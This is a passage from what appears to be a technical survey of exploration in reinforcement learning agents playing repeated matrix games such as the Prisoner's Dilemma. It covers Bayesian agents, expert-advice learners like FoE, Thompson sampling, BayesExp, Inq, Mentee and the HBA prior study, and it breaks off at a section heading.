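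Poland and Hutter describe such an environment, which they call "unfair". An agent that dogmatically repeats its first move, whichever move that was, loses nothing, but an agent that switches even once suffers the maximum loss in every later round. They remark that any sensible strategy will soon explore both moves and lose heavily as a result.

Asymptotic optimality is also a questionable standard in such cases. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it has trapped itself in a "hell", because no policy could do better from there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that provokes the unforgiving opponent and then defects forever meets this standard. It earns 1 point per round, the most it can still get, although it could have earned 3.

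Leike and colleagues distinguish the two situations by a condition they call recoverability. Roughly, an agent that has played badly for a long time must be able to switch to the best policy and regain nearly all of the value it would have had by playing well from the start. The unforgiving opponent fails this condition under any discounting. The three-step player always returns to cooperation after three cooperative moves, but whether the agent regains nearly all of the value depends on how heavily it discounts future rewards. Over three rounds without reward, it loses 27 per cent of the value of lasting cooperation with γ = 0.9 and 3 per cent with γ = 0.99. Under geometric discounting this share never shrinks, so even the three-step player fails the strict condition, while an agent with a growing horizon loses a smaller and smaller share over the same three rounds.

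## Learners that explore by rule

The 2005 experiment included a rival learner, FoE ("Follow or Explore"), that did cooperate with the three-step player. FoE has a list of fixed strategies and usually follows the one that has done best so far, but it occasionally picks one at random, regardless of expected reward. It doesn't model its opponent or search a tree.

### Judging a strategy over several rounds

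FoE is a form of prediction with expert advice, where the "experts" are the strategies on the list. Such methods are usually designed to keep regret low, meaning the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponent's moves.

This measure fails when the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 300 points. Against the same 100 cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned 400, so the agent's regret is 100. But constant defection against tit-for-tat actually earns 103. De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that a learner that minimizes regret will therefore learn to defect all the time.

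The Strategic Experts Algorithm follows each strategy for a block of rounds and judges it only by what it earned in its own blocks. The first time the algorithm picks a strategy, the block lasts one round, the second time two rounds, and so on. In block i, it picks a strategy at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff.

In the long run, this learner earns at least as much per round as the best strategy on its list would have earned alone, provided that the opponent is "flexible". An opponent is flexible if the average reward from following a strategy approaches the same limit whatever happened before. The three-step player meets this condition for constant cooperation. From any starting point, the average over s rounds falls short of 3 by at most 9/s, because the agent goes without reward for at most three rounds. The unforgiving opponent,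 who defects forever after one defection, is not flexible. De Farias and Megiddo describe another opponent, who becomes easy to beat only if the learner's opening moves match a secret string. If the string has ten moves, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it, and the learner can't try again.

The guarantee has no time limit, and the wait can be very long. Suppose the list contains only "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the opponent is the three-step player. If each block of cooperation has to start from scratch, cooperation's average doesn't overtake defection's until the seventh block of cooperation. With an exploration rate of 1/i, reaching that block takes several hundred thousand blocks on average. Most of these are blocks of defection, which keep getting longer, so more than 10^11 rounds go by.

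### How FoE works

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, credit de Farias and Megiddo with solving the tit-for-tat problem, and add a bound on the speed of learning. For the matrix games, they gave FoE 16 strategies. Each is a table with one move for each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round, which allows 2^4 = 16 different tables. In block τ, FoE does the following:

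1. With probability τ^(−1/4), it explores by picking one of the 16 strategies, all equally likely.
2. Otherwise, it takes the strategy with the lowest estimated loss, after changing each estimate by a random amount so that an opponent can't predict its choice.
3. It plays the chosen strategy for B rounds, where B grows slowly with τ.
4. It divides the loss from the block by the probability of having picked that strategy, and adds the result to the strategy's estimate.

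The division in step 4 makes up for the blocks in which FoE played something else. If FoE explores 20 per cent of the time, each strategy has a 1 in 80 chance of being explored in a given block, so FoE multiplies the loss from an exploratory block by 80. The resulting estimates are right on average but noisy. The original version learns only from exploratory blocks. For most of their simulations, Poland and Hutter used a faster variant that learns from every block.

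They prove that for any strategy i on a list of n, after T rounds,

$$\frac1T\,\mathbf E\,L^{\text{FoE}}_{1:T}\;\le\;\frac1T\,L^{i}_{1:T}+O\bigl(n^2\,T^{-1/10}\bigr)$$

Here L is the total loss, with each round's loss scaled to between 0 and 1. The bound holds for any opponent, but it compares FoE with what strategy i would have achieved in FoE's situation, including the consequences of FoE's earlier moves.

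Halving the error term requires a game 1,024 times as long. With 16 strategies, n² is 256, so if the constant factor in the big-O bound is 1, the error term falls below the largest possible loss only after about 10^24 rounds. Poland and Hutter note that a different analysis improves the rate to nearly T^(−1/3). Even so, the proof doesn't explain FoE's results in the simulations, which lasted 20,000 rounds.

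### Results against fixed opponents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FoE learned to cooperate with the three-step player and, according to Poland and Hutter, with "even harder instances". In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with both the two-step and three-step players. It also beat the stubborn opponents in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, whereas the Bayesian agent gave in to them.

FoE was much slower than the Bayesian agent, which settled on its behavior within 100 rounds. In the Stag Hunt, the original FoE needed 100,000 rounds to reach the average that the faster variant reached in 20,000, and its results varied twice as much.

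FoE's strategies remember only one previous round, as do the opponents in the Bayesian agent's model class. This limit matters less for FoE because it only has to find a strategy that works against the three-step player, not model why that player cooperates. "Always cooperate" works and requires no memory.

### How long a block must be

Block length determines which strategy looks better. The next table shows what constant defection and constant cooperation earn in one block against the three-step player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three-step player is "ready" if the agent cooperated on its last three moves.

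| Rounds in block | After defection: defect / cooperate | Opponent ready: defect / cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| 2 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 6 |
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 12 |
| 5 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 15 |

In one-round blocks, defection always earns more than cooperation. Starting from scratch, cooperation needs at least five rounds to earn more. In the simulations, the block length B was τ^0.24, which reaches 5 at block 818, or after about 2,800 rounds if we round B down. The theorem uses τ^(1/8), which reaches 5 only at block 390,625, after about 1.5 million rounds. With that schedule, a game of 20,000 rounds would never have blocks longer than three rounds.

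Two of the 16 strategies lead to lasting cooperation with this player from any starting point. They differ only in what they do after the agent alone has defected. Between block 818 and the end of the game, FoE would be expected to try one or the other in about 55 exploratory blocks, so it had enough evidence to prefer them.

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with the three-step player from scratch takes seven rounds to earn more than defecting, and blocks of that length begin only around round 16,900. FoE probably learned before then, from cooperation that carried over from one block to the next. Once the opponent is ready to cooperate, cooperating earns more than defecting even in a single round (4 points instead of 3).

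### Why single random moves are not enough

Many learning programs explore one move at a time. Suppose a learner normally defects but cooperates at random in 5 per cent of rounds. It will make three cooperative moves in a row about once in 8,000 tries, and add the fourth, which secures lasting cooperation, about once in 160,000. After three cooperative moves, it will usually defect and collect 4 points. If it credits that reward to its latest move, it will rate defection highly. FoE, by contrast, has a 1 in 8 chance of choosing a suitable strategy each time it explores, however long the block is.

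The usual practice of reducing random exploration over time makes things worse. If the learner makes a random move in round t with probability 1/t, and half of these moves are cooperative, the probability of three random cooperative moves in a row starting in round t is 1/(8t(t+1)(t+2)). These probabilities sum to 1/32 over an infinitely long game, so the learner will most likely never make three in a row. A slower decline would fix this case, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the learner could still miss rarer opportunities.

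Lattimore and Hutter solve the problem with bursts of random moves. Their agent starts a burst in round t with probability 1/t, and then chooses its moves by coin toss for about log t rounds. Outside the bursts, it acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. Once the bursts last four rounds, each has at least a 1/16 chance of containing four cooperative moves in a row. The number of bursts has no limit, so the agent will eventually discover the three-step player's cooperation, but the first 60,000 rounds contain only about a dozen bursts on average. Lattimore and Hutter show that the bursts must grow longer, because some environments reward only long unbroken runs.

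### Bayesian agents with added exploration

Other researchers kept the Bayesian mixture but changed how the agent uses it to choose actions. Their guarantees are versions of asymptotic optimality, which concerns the agent's shortfall from the best value still achievable. The strong version requires the shortfall to go to zero, the weak version requires its average over time to go to zero, and optimality "in mean" requires its expected value to go to zero. The table lists the results from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter, and Cohen and colleagues for agents whose model class contains the true environment.

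| Agent | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's burst explorer | weak | deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | none on discounting |
| BayesExp | weak | effective horizon grows more slowly than elapsed time |
| Inq | strong | effective horizon stays bounded |
| Optimism | weak | restricted classes of environments |

Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the thesis leaves that question open. It proves that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, a property that neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it.

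#### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent draws one model at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. It acts for a whole effective horizon as if that model were true, then draws again.

Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a weight of 1/8 to the three-step player and 7/8 to the constant defector. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never explores, because 1/8 is below its threshold of 0.22. The Thompson agent draws the three-step player in one of every eight intervals on average, so with 29-round intervals it should make its first attempt within a few hundred rounds. It then cooperates without weighing the chance that its opponent is the constant defector, and it learns which opponent it faces in the fourth round of that attempt.

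If the opponent turns out to be the constant defector, the agent keeps cooperating until the interval ends and loses 29 points, whereas a careful test would have lost 4. But the agent needs the long interval, because if it drew a new model every round, it would have to draw the three-step player three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/512.

Thompson sampling also needs less search depth. An agent that treats the three-step player as certain prefers to cooperate once it looks five rounds ahead, while the Bayesian agent with a weight of 1/8 needed a depth of 19. The search must still be deep enough to cover the whole plan. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter had both agents look for a hidden source of reward in a 10-by-10 maze, planning six steps ahead. Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent. When it drew a model that put the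 reward more than six steps away, it had no useful plan, and when it reached the supposed location, it waited there until it was time to draw another model. With ten steps and equal computing time, it came closer to the Bayesian agent's performance, because planning with one model takes less computation than planning with a mixture.

The proof idea in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also helps explain how the method handles pessimistic beliefs. If a model overestimates reward, the agent tries the model's plan and discovers the error. A model that underestimates reward, such as the constant defector, is harder to refute because following its plan never produces contrary evidence. It loses weight only when the agent draws a better model and earns more than the pessimistic one predicted.

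The thesis also shows that the average loss per round of an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean approaches zero if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the agent's effective horizon grows, but not too fast. The three-step player allows recovery under such a horizon, so a Thompson agent with this player in its model class would eventually average close to 3 points per round.

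#### BayesExp and Inq

BayesExp calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring for a whole effective horizon. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it follows the plan that promises the most information and ignores reward until the horizon ends. Otherwise it plays one round as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The threshold gradually falls to zero.

Information here means the expected change in the agent's weights. With a weight of 1/8 on the three-step player, making three cooperative moves and seeing the opponent's next reply would reveal whether the opponent is that player, yielding 0.54 bits. With a weight of 1/100, the same test would yield 0.08 bits. BayesExp therefore runs the test as soon as its threshold is below the test's expected information, if its horizon covers at least four rounds. It ignores how much reward the test gives up, so it also explores when a Bayes-optimal agent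 would consider that loss too large.

Inq, introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that rises with the expected information. Cohen and colleagues give a very similar formula for their later agent Mentee:

$$\beta=\sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Bigl\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

V is the information the agent could have expected, k rounds ago, to gain from m rounds of exploration, and η is a constant. The terms with k above zero keep the probability up while the agent is partway through an experiment.

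In our example with η = 1, this formula gives a 1 to 2 per cent chance of exploring in each round while the agent is defecting. The agent decides anew each round, so a run of exploratory moves often breaks off. With a discount factor of 0.9, two exploratory moves in a row are enough, because even a Bayes-optimal agent would then find a single further cooperative move worth making. The agent would still wait at least a couple of thousand rounds on average for such a run. But its probability of exploring, unlike that of an agent that explores randomly at a rate of 1/t, doesn't fall until it has learned what there is to learn, so it will eventually complete the run.

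Inq can stop exploring in the long run because its prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information it can gain. Its guarantee is the strongest in the table, but no computable agent can achieve it for all computable environments. Inq is computable for smaller classes, such as a finite list of opponents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* suggests that the guarantee would fail with an unbounded horizon, because the agent might start to give weight to distant effects faster than it could learn about them.

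#### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts on the plausible model with the highest expected reward until the evidence rules that model out. It would cooperate with the three-step player from the start, however small that player's weight, as long as the model of that player counts as plausible.

If the list contains n-step players for every n from 1 to 10, each refusal rules out one of them, and the next needs only one more cooperative move, so the agent keeps cooperating. If the opponent never responds, the agent gives up after eleven moves, having lost 11 points. With no upper limit on n, it would cooperate with a constant defector forever, because there would always be another model that needs only one more cooperative move. This is one reason guarantees for optimism need a restricted class of environments.

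### The price of trying everything

The class of all computable environments is so large that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore an extreme amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. They assume the true environment offers no way to get near-maximum reward forever.

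The proof starts with an agent that tries some plan only nine times. Another computable environment behaves just like the agent's own until the tenth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would miss the reward and would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same argument works for any other number of attempts. For weakly optimal agents, it applies to situations that recur in a steady fraction of rounds.

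Some of these plans may destroy the agent. If a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying it, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1−ε)^N. With ε at 1 per cent, this bound is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it becomes "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to cause its own destruction. They find that this result applies to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, even where the assumption about maximum reward fails.

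The unforgiving opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma poses a milder version of the same problem. An agent whose guarantee covers all computable environments must eventually test whether this opponent tolerates defection, and the test ends their cooperation. The same willingness to explore lets the agent discover that the three-step player cooperates. An agent with a short list of possible opponents doesn't have to explore this much, because a few tests may be enough to identify the one it faces.

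Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a human or another program. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs. When it could learn enough from the mentor, it lets the mentor choose the move with the probability given by the formula above. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of letting the mentor choose goes to zero, if Mentee's effective horizon is bounded and its model classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy.

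Mentee was tested in a maze where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and higher than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

This makes exploration safe only if the mentor is safe, and Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Mentee's guaranteed performance is also no better than its mentor's. If the mentor always defects, Mentee is guaranteed only 1 point per round against the three-step player, and its exploration would never include the three cooperative moves it needs to see.

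## Planning against a list of candidate opponents

Some Bayesian agents consider only a short list of candidate opponent strategies. Each candidate specifies a reply to every possible history, so the agent can calculate how that candidate would respond to a long run of cooperation without having tried one. If the list includes three-step tit-for-tat, the agent only has to find out whether it faces that candidate or another one, rather than learn the strategy from counts of past replies.

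### Opponents as finite automata

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) represented opponents as finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states, makes a set move in each, and changes state according to the other player's move. Tit-for-tat needs two states. Three-step tit-for-tat needs four, one for each length of the agent's current run of cooperation, from zero to three. Carmel and Markovitch's program inferred an automaton from the opponent's past behavior and calculated the best strategy against it.

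An agent that holds only one such model has no reason to explore. If the opponent has always answered defection with defection, a one-state automaton that always defects fits the history perfectly, and the best reply to that automaton is to defect. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) added an exploration strategy, which significantly improved the agent's results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998) replaced the single model with a weighted set of models. The agent valued each move for both its long-run reward and what it would reveal about the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this look-ahead did better than other exploration methods.

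The agent's beliefs stay simple when every candidate is deterministic. Each move by the opponent eliminates the candidates that would have played differently and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. With ten candidates, there are at most 1,023 possible sets of survivors. A planner can merge branches that lead to the same survivors in the same internal states, much as dynamic programming did in the two-opponent problem.

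### The 78-game study

In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019, first published in 2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy investigated whether the prior still matters when an agent can identify its opponent quickly. Their agent, HBA (Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination), is a Bayesian expectimax agent with a moving horizon.

The agent played 78 games with two players and two moves each. In every game, both players rank the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties, and the ranks serve as payoffs. The set contains every distinct game of this kind, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. The two players like the same outcome best in 21 of the games, such as the Stag Hunt, and different outcomes in the other 57.

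HBA always had ten candidates: the true opponent and nine others generated at random. Albrecht and colleagues ran the whole experiment with three kinds of candidates:

- Leaders, followers and triggers each aim for a particular sequence of joint moves. If the agent deviates, a leader punishes it, a follower restarts at a random point in the sequence, and a trigger abandons the sequence for good.
- Decision trees choose a move from the agent's last three moves, without any randomness. A genetic algorithm bred them, favoring trees that earned high payoffs and differed from the rest.
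- Small neural networks, bred in a similar way, turn both players' last two moves into a probability for the next move.

The true opponent was either another randomly generated player of the same kind, in games of 100 rounds, or one of two simple learners, in games of 10,000 rounds. One learner, a "fictitious player", predicts the agent's next move from the overall frequency of its past moves, then makes the best move for the current round. The other is a conditioned version that keeps separate frequencies for each pair of moves in the previous round. Both always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round. For the matches against learners, Albrecht and colleagues therefore excluded that game and all others in which the opponent had a move that was always better, leaving 48 games.

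The comparison covered ten ways of setting the prior. The uniform prior gives each candidate a weight of 1/10. The random prior gives half the candidates 0.0001 each and divides the remaining probability equally among the others. Four "value priors" favor candidates according to the payoffs they would make possible for the agent, the opponent or both. The remaining four use linear programming to minimize the worst-case expected loss from planning against the wrong candidate.

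### Why the prior matters after the agent knows its opponent

HBA often identified the true opponent within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. But the prior still affected its average payoff long afterwards, with every kind of candidate and opponent, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves, to which the opponent adapts. The opponent may therefore have learned to expect the wrong behavior from the agent before the agent has identified it.

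The Stag Hunt shows how this can happen with a fictitious player. With payoffs of 4 for hunting the stag together, 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for hunting alone, the fictitious player cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far. (This assumes that it starts without any expectations.) If the agent's prior leads it to defect in the first k rounds, it must then cooperate k + 1 times without a response before the opponent joins in. Over the next h rounds, that plan earns (k + 1) + 4(h − k − 1) points, while continued defection earns 2h. Changing course is worthwhile if

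$$h>\tfrac32\,(k+1)$$

An agent that searches five rounds ahead can recover cooperation after two early defections. After three, it would need to search seven rounds ahead, so it defects again, and each further defection raises the required depth by a round and a half. The agent may stay in mutual defection for the rest of the 10,000 rounds even if it knows exactly which opponent it is playing. An agent that had a different prior and happened to cooperate at the start earns twice as much.

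A deep enough search reduces this effect of the prior, because it covers enough future rounds for the gains from restoring cooperation to exceed the payoff the agent loses by restoring it. Albrecht and colleagues found this pattern when the agent played against the fictitious player in games where both players prefer the same outcome.

Early moves can also influence an opponent's behavior in a useful way. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports an experiment where visitors to a science exhibition played against HBA. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA influenced people's expectations so that both sides ended up cooperating.

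### How a deeper search can increase the effect of the prior

In other games, a deeper search made the prior matter more. Albrecht and colleagues explain that some candidates behave alike in the near future and differ only later. An agent with a shallow search can't distinguish between them, so it makes the same opening move under any prior. An agent with a somewhat deeper search can, so its opening move depends on which candidate it considers more likely.

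For example, suppose an agent with the 2005 rewards faces one of two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both cooperate in the first three rounds whatever the agent does. From round 4 on, the lenient one keeps cooperating, while the strict one cooperates only if the agent cooperated in round 1. Let q be the prior weight of the strict opponent and d the search depth. Cooperating in round 1 costs the agent 1 point, and against the strict opponent it brings 3 points more in each round from the fourth on. The agent therefore cooperates in round 1 if

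$$3q\,(d-3)>1$$

| Search depth | First move if q = 0.5 | First move if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | defect | defect |
| 4 to 6 | cooperate | defect |
| 7 or more | cooperate | cooperate |

If the opponent is strict, an agent that cooperates in round 1 can defect from then on and earn 4 points per round. An agent that defects in round 1 earns 1 point per round from round 4 on, however deeply it searches later. At search depths 4 to 6, which of these results occurs depends on the agent's prior. The prior makes no difference at other depths, since both agents defect in round 1 at smaller depths and both cooperate at greater ones.

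### Priors that favor profitable opponents

One of the value priors, the Utility prior, gives more weight to candidates from which the agent could earn more. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a longer article that includes the same study, Albrecht and colleagues define it as

$$P(\theta)\;\propto\;U(\theta)^{10}$$

U(θ) is the total the agent would earn in the first five rounds by playing optimally against candidate θ. Because of the exponent, a candidate with twice the U(θ) gets 1,024 times the weight.

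The Utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff compared with the uniform prior. The Stackelberg prior, which is based on the opponent's payoff, raised that payoff and both the sum and product of the two players' payoffs. The random prior also concentrates its weight on fewer candidates, but it had no consistent effect. The improvement therefore came from which candidates the prior gave more weight, even though the prior didn't affect who the opponent actually was.

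Albrecht and colleagues compare this to "optimism in uncertainty", the principle behind the optimistic learners described earlier. The agent commits to profitable candidates without evidence that they are more likely. If the opponent is one of them, the agent's opening moves suit it and the interaction goes as planned. If not, the agent soon finds out and adjusts. Under a uniform prior, the opening moves have to suit ten unrelated candidates at once.

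This advantage probably depends on limited search. In the 100-round games, the true opponent came from the same random process as the other nine candidates, so the uniform prior was accurate. An agent that searched to the end of the game could not have improved its average total by using any other prior. A bias toward profitable candidates can help an agent with a short search because it partly makes up for the rewards the search misses beyond the last level of the tree.

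Optimism can also lower the agent's reward. Suppose the agent's only candidates are an opponent who always cooperates and the unforgiving one, who never cooperates again after a defection. With equal weights and the 2005 rewards, a patient agent keeps cooperating and earns 3 points per round. But because the agent could earn 20 points in five rounds from the first opponent and only 16 from the second, the Utility prior lowers the weight of the unforgiving opponent from 50 to about 10 per cent. The agent then defects, and earns 4 points per round against the opponent who always cooperates and 1 against the unforgiving one. If both opponents are equally common, that averages only 2.5 points per round.

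### The weight of three-step tit-for-tat

Suppose the list contains the three-step player and nine others who behave like constant defectors whenever the agent tests for the three-step player. The uniform prior gives the three-step player a weight of 10 per cent. According to the earlier depth formula, the agent must then search 22 rounds ahead to find a test worthwhile. With the 2005 rewards, the agent could earn 7 points in five rounds from the three-step player (0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 4) and 5 from a constant defector. The Utility prior multiplies the three-step player's weight relative to a constant defector's by (7/5)^10, or about 29. This raises the three-step player's weight to 76 per cent, and a search depth of 5 is enough.

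With the payoffs used in the study, the same prior doesn't help. Cooperating four times and then defecting earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 10 points from the three-step player, the same as constant defection. The three-step player's weight therefore stays at 1/10, and the required depth is 38. The corresponding linear-programming prior is even less favorable if these two players are the only candidates. Mistaking the three-step player for a constant defector loses no points within five rounds, while the opposite mistake loses 4, so this prior gives the three-step player the smallest weight allowed.

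More attractive candidates on the list reduce its weight further. The next table shows the Utility prior for five candidates, each of which would have 20 per cent under the uniform prior.

| Candidate | Best total, 2005 rewards | Weight | Best total, study's payoffs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20 | 90% | 20 | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat | 16 | 9.7% | 16 | 9.6% |
| Two-step tit-for-tat | 10 | 0.09% | 12 | 0.54% |
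| Three-step tit-for-tat | 7 | 0.0025% | 10 | 0.09% |
| Always defects | 5 | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.09% |

The five-round window lowers the weight of any opponent who is slow to respond. With a 20-round window and the study's payoffs, the three-step player's weight would be about 2 per cent, roughly 24 times as high as with five rounds.

Even so, an agent with the prior in the last column can find the three-step player by searching only four rounds ahead. In round 1, the agent defects because it expects an opponent who always cooperates. The opponent defects too, which rules out the two most attractive candidates and raises the weight of two-step tit-for-tat to 76 per cent. The agent then cooperates in rounds 2, 3 and 4 to get the two-step player to cooperate, but the opponent still defects in round 4. Three-step tit-for-tat and constant defection are now equally likely, and the agent has already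 made the three cooperative moves that the three-step player requires. Cooperating once more is worth 10 points on average over the next four rounds and defecting is worth 9, so the agent cooperates, and the opponent does too.

If all five candidates had started with equal weights, the agent would have needed a depth of 7 to begin the run. The payoff-shaped prior helps the agent discover the three-step player despite giving that player less than a two-hundredth of the weight it would have under a uniform prior. This happens because a more promising candidate, two-step tit-for-tat, requires nearly the same moves. Without two-step tit-for-tat on the list, the three-step player and the constant defector would have equal weights after round 1, and the agent would need a greater depth to begin the run.

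### Rare strategies and missing candidates

The 78-game study is weaker evidence about rare cooperative strategies than its range of games suggests. Under the uniform prior, the true opponent always started with a weight of 1/10. The random prior gave it a weight of only 0.0001 about half the time, but this caused no consistent harm, presumably because the agent could soon identify the opponent from ordinary play. If each observed move is twice as likely under the true candidate as under its rivals, eleven rounds make up for a starting weight 2,000 times smaller.

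An agent that keeps defecting cannot tell three-step tit-for-tat from a constant defector. The study's decision trees and neural networks should have been easier to identify, because the programs that bred them rewarded differences between candidates. A decision tree that looks at the agent's last three moves can represent three-step tit-for-tat, but this is only one of 256 possible rules, and the Prisoner's Dilemma was only one of 78 games. We can therefore learn little about this opponent from averages over many games.

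Even with the right candidate on the list, the agent must account for how its beliefs will change. The formula in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* updates the weights along each branch of the tree. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original definition of HBA instead uses the present weights throughout the tree. Under that definition, with the 2005 rewards and a weight of 1/10 on the three-step player, the agent would assign only a one-in-ten chance to a cooperative reply in every round after a completed run, however many cooperative replies the branch already contained. Continued cooperation would then be worth 0.3 points per round and defection at least 1, so the agent would not start the run at any search depth.

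A list can also lack the true opponent. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that must choose the same side as a partner who alternates between left and right. If the agent's only candidate alternates in the opposite order, the agent chooses the wrong side every time. They suggest adding a model that learns from the opponent's behavior, so that the predictions eventually become accurate. But such a model can't learn how the opponent responds to three cooperative moves in a row if the agent never makes them. Albrecht and colleagues therefore think separate exploration methods may be worthwhile when an agent searches to a fixed depth or learns new candidates during play.

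## Two Bayesian agents facing each other

A fixed opponent follows the same rule throughout the game, but another learner changes its behavior as it gathers experience. Poland and Hutter also had their two learners, the Bayesian agent AIξ and the rule-based explorer FoE, play each other and copies of themselves. They repeated each match involving FoE ten times.

These matches included a fifth game, Matching Pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player gets 4 points if the sides match, and the second gets 4 if they differ.

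| Game | AIξ against AIξ | AIξ against FoE |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | same moves every round; no cooperation at different depths | mostly mutual defection |
| Stag Hunt | same moves every round | mutual cooperation in almost half the runs |
| Chicken | same moves every round; with different depths, the deeper agent dominates | AIξ usually dominates |
| Battle of the Sexes | they take turns | AIξ always dominates |
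| Matching Pennies | the first player always wins, unless something breaks the symmetry | even, after a small early gain for AIξ |

Two FoE learners usually ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they cooperated in almost half the runs of the Stag Hunt.

### Identical agents

Two AIξ agents with the same search depth are deterministic and start with the same beliefs. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken are also symmetric, so both agents make the same move in each round. Poland and Hutter say that this prevents the agents from learning correctly.

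Neither agent ever sees a round in which only one of them cooperates, so each agent's estimates of what follows such a round stay at 1/2, and two of the four cells in its reward table stay empty. The fictitious reward for untested moves must therefore have remained in its calculations for the entire game. When one agent changes its move to test an empty cell, the other changes too, and the cell stays empty.

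In Battle of the Sexes, the same pair of moves gives one agent 4 points and the other 2, so their experiences soon differ. They learn to take turns, which earns each an average of 3 points per round.

Poland and Hutter tried to break the symmetry by giving the second agent a different search depth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents then didn't learn to cooperate at all. In Chicken, an agent with a depth of 9 became the "dominant defector", which leaves the work to the other agent, so the extra level of search changed which agent got the larger share.

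### A fast learner against a slow one

FoE plays almost at random at first, while AIξ adapts within a few dozen rounds. Against a player who tosses a coin, defecting earns AIξ 1 point more per round than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and half a point more in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. AIξ therefore tends to defect early, and FoE has to adapt to that.

In Chicken, FoE's best reply to constant defection is to cooperate, which earns it 1 point instead of 0 and leaves AIξ in the better position. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to defect often enough at the start that AIξ gave in first. AIξ's speed was an advantage against FoE, although its weak exploration had made it give in to the stubborn opponent in the same game.

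In the Stag Hunt, each player does best to copy what the other usually does. Chance differences in FoE's early moves can therefore lead to lasting cooperation or lasting defection, which would explain the nearly even split. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more in the current round even against a player who always cooperates, so early cooperation that arises by chance doesn't reinforce itself. AIξ and FoE sometimes learned to cooperate in this game after one or two of the four possible pairs of previous moves, but not in general.

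### Why mutual defection can last

Suppose two learners have been defecting, and one of them cooperates once as an experiment. It earns 0 points and records another defection by the other learner. The other earns 4 points, which gives it a reason to keep defecting. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round. Two learners may have to experiment at about the same time to discover that they could both do better.

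Game theorists call the resulting situation a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define it by two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is the best reply to what that player believes about the others.
- Each player's beliefs predict the actual course of play correctly.

The second condition doesn't restrict beliefs about moves that nobody makes. Suppose two players with the 2005 rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 both follow three-step tit-for-tat, and each is certain that the other always defects. Both start by defecting and keep defecting, because neither sees the three cooperative moves in a row that would make it cooperate. Each predicts every move correctly, and defecting is the best reply to its belief. Yet either player could get the other to cooperate by cooperating three times in a row. Counting the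 three rounds without reward, this would be worth as much as a steady 2.19 points per round, instead of the 1 point they get by defecting.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

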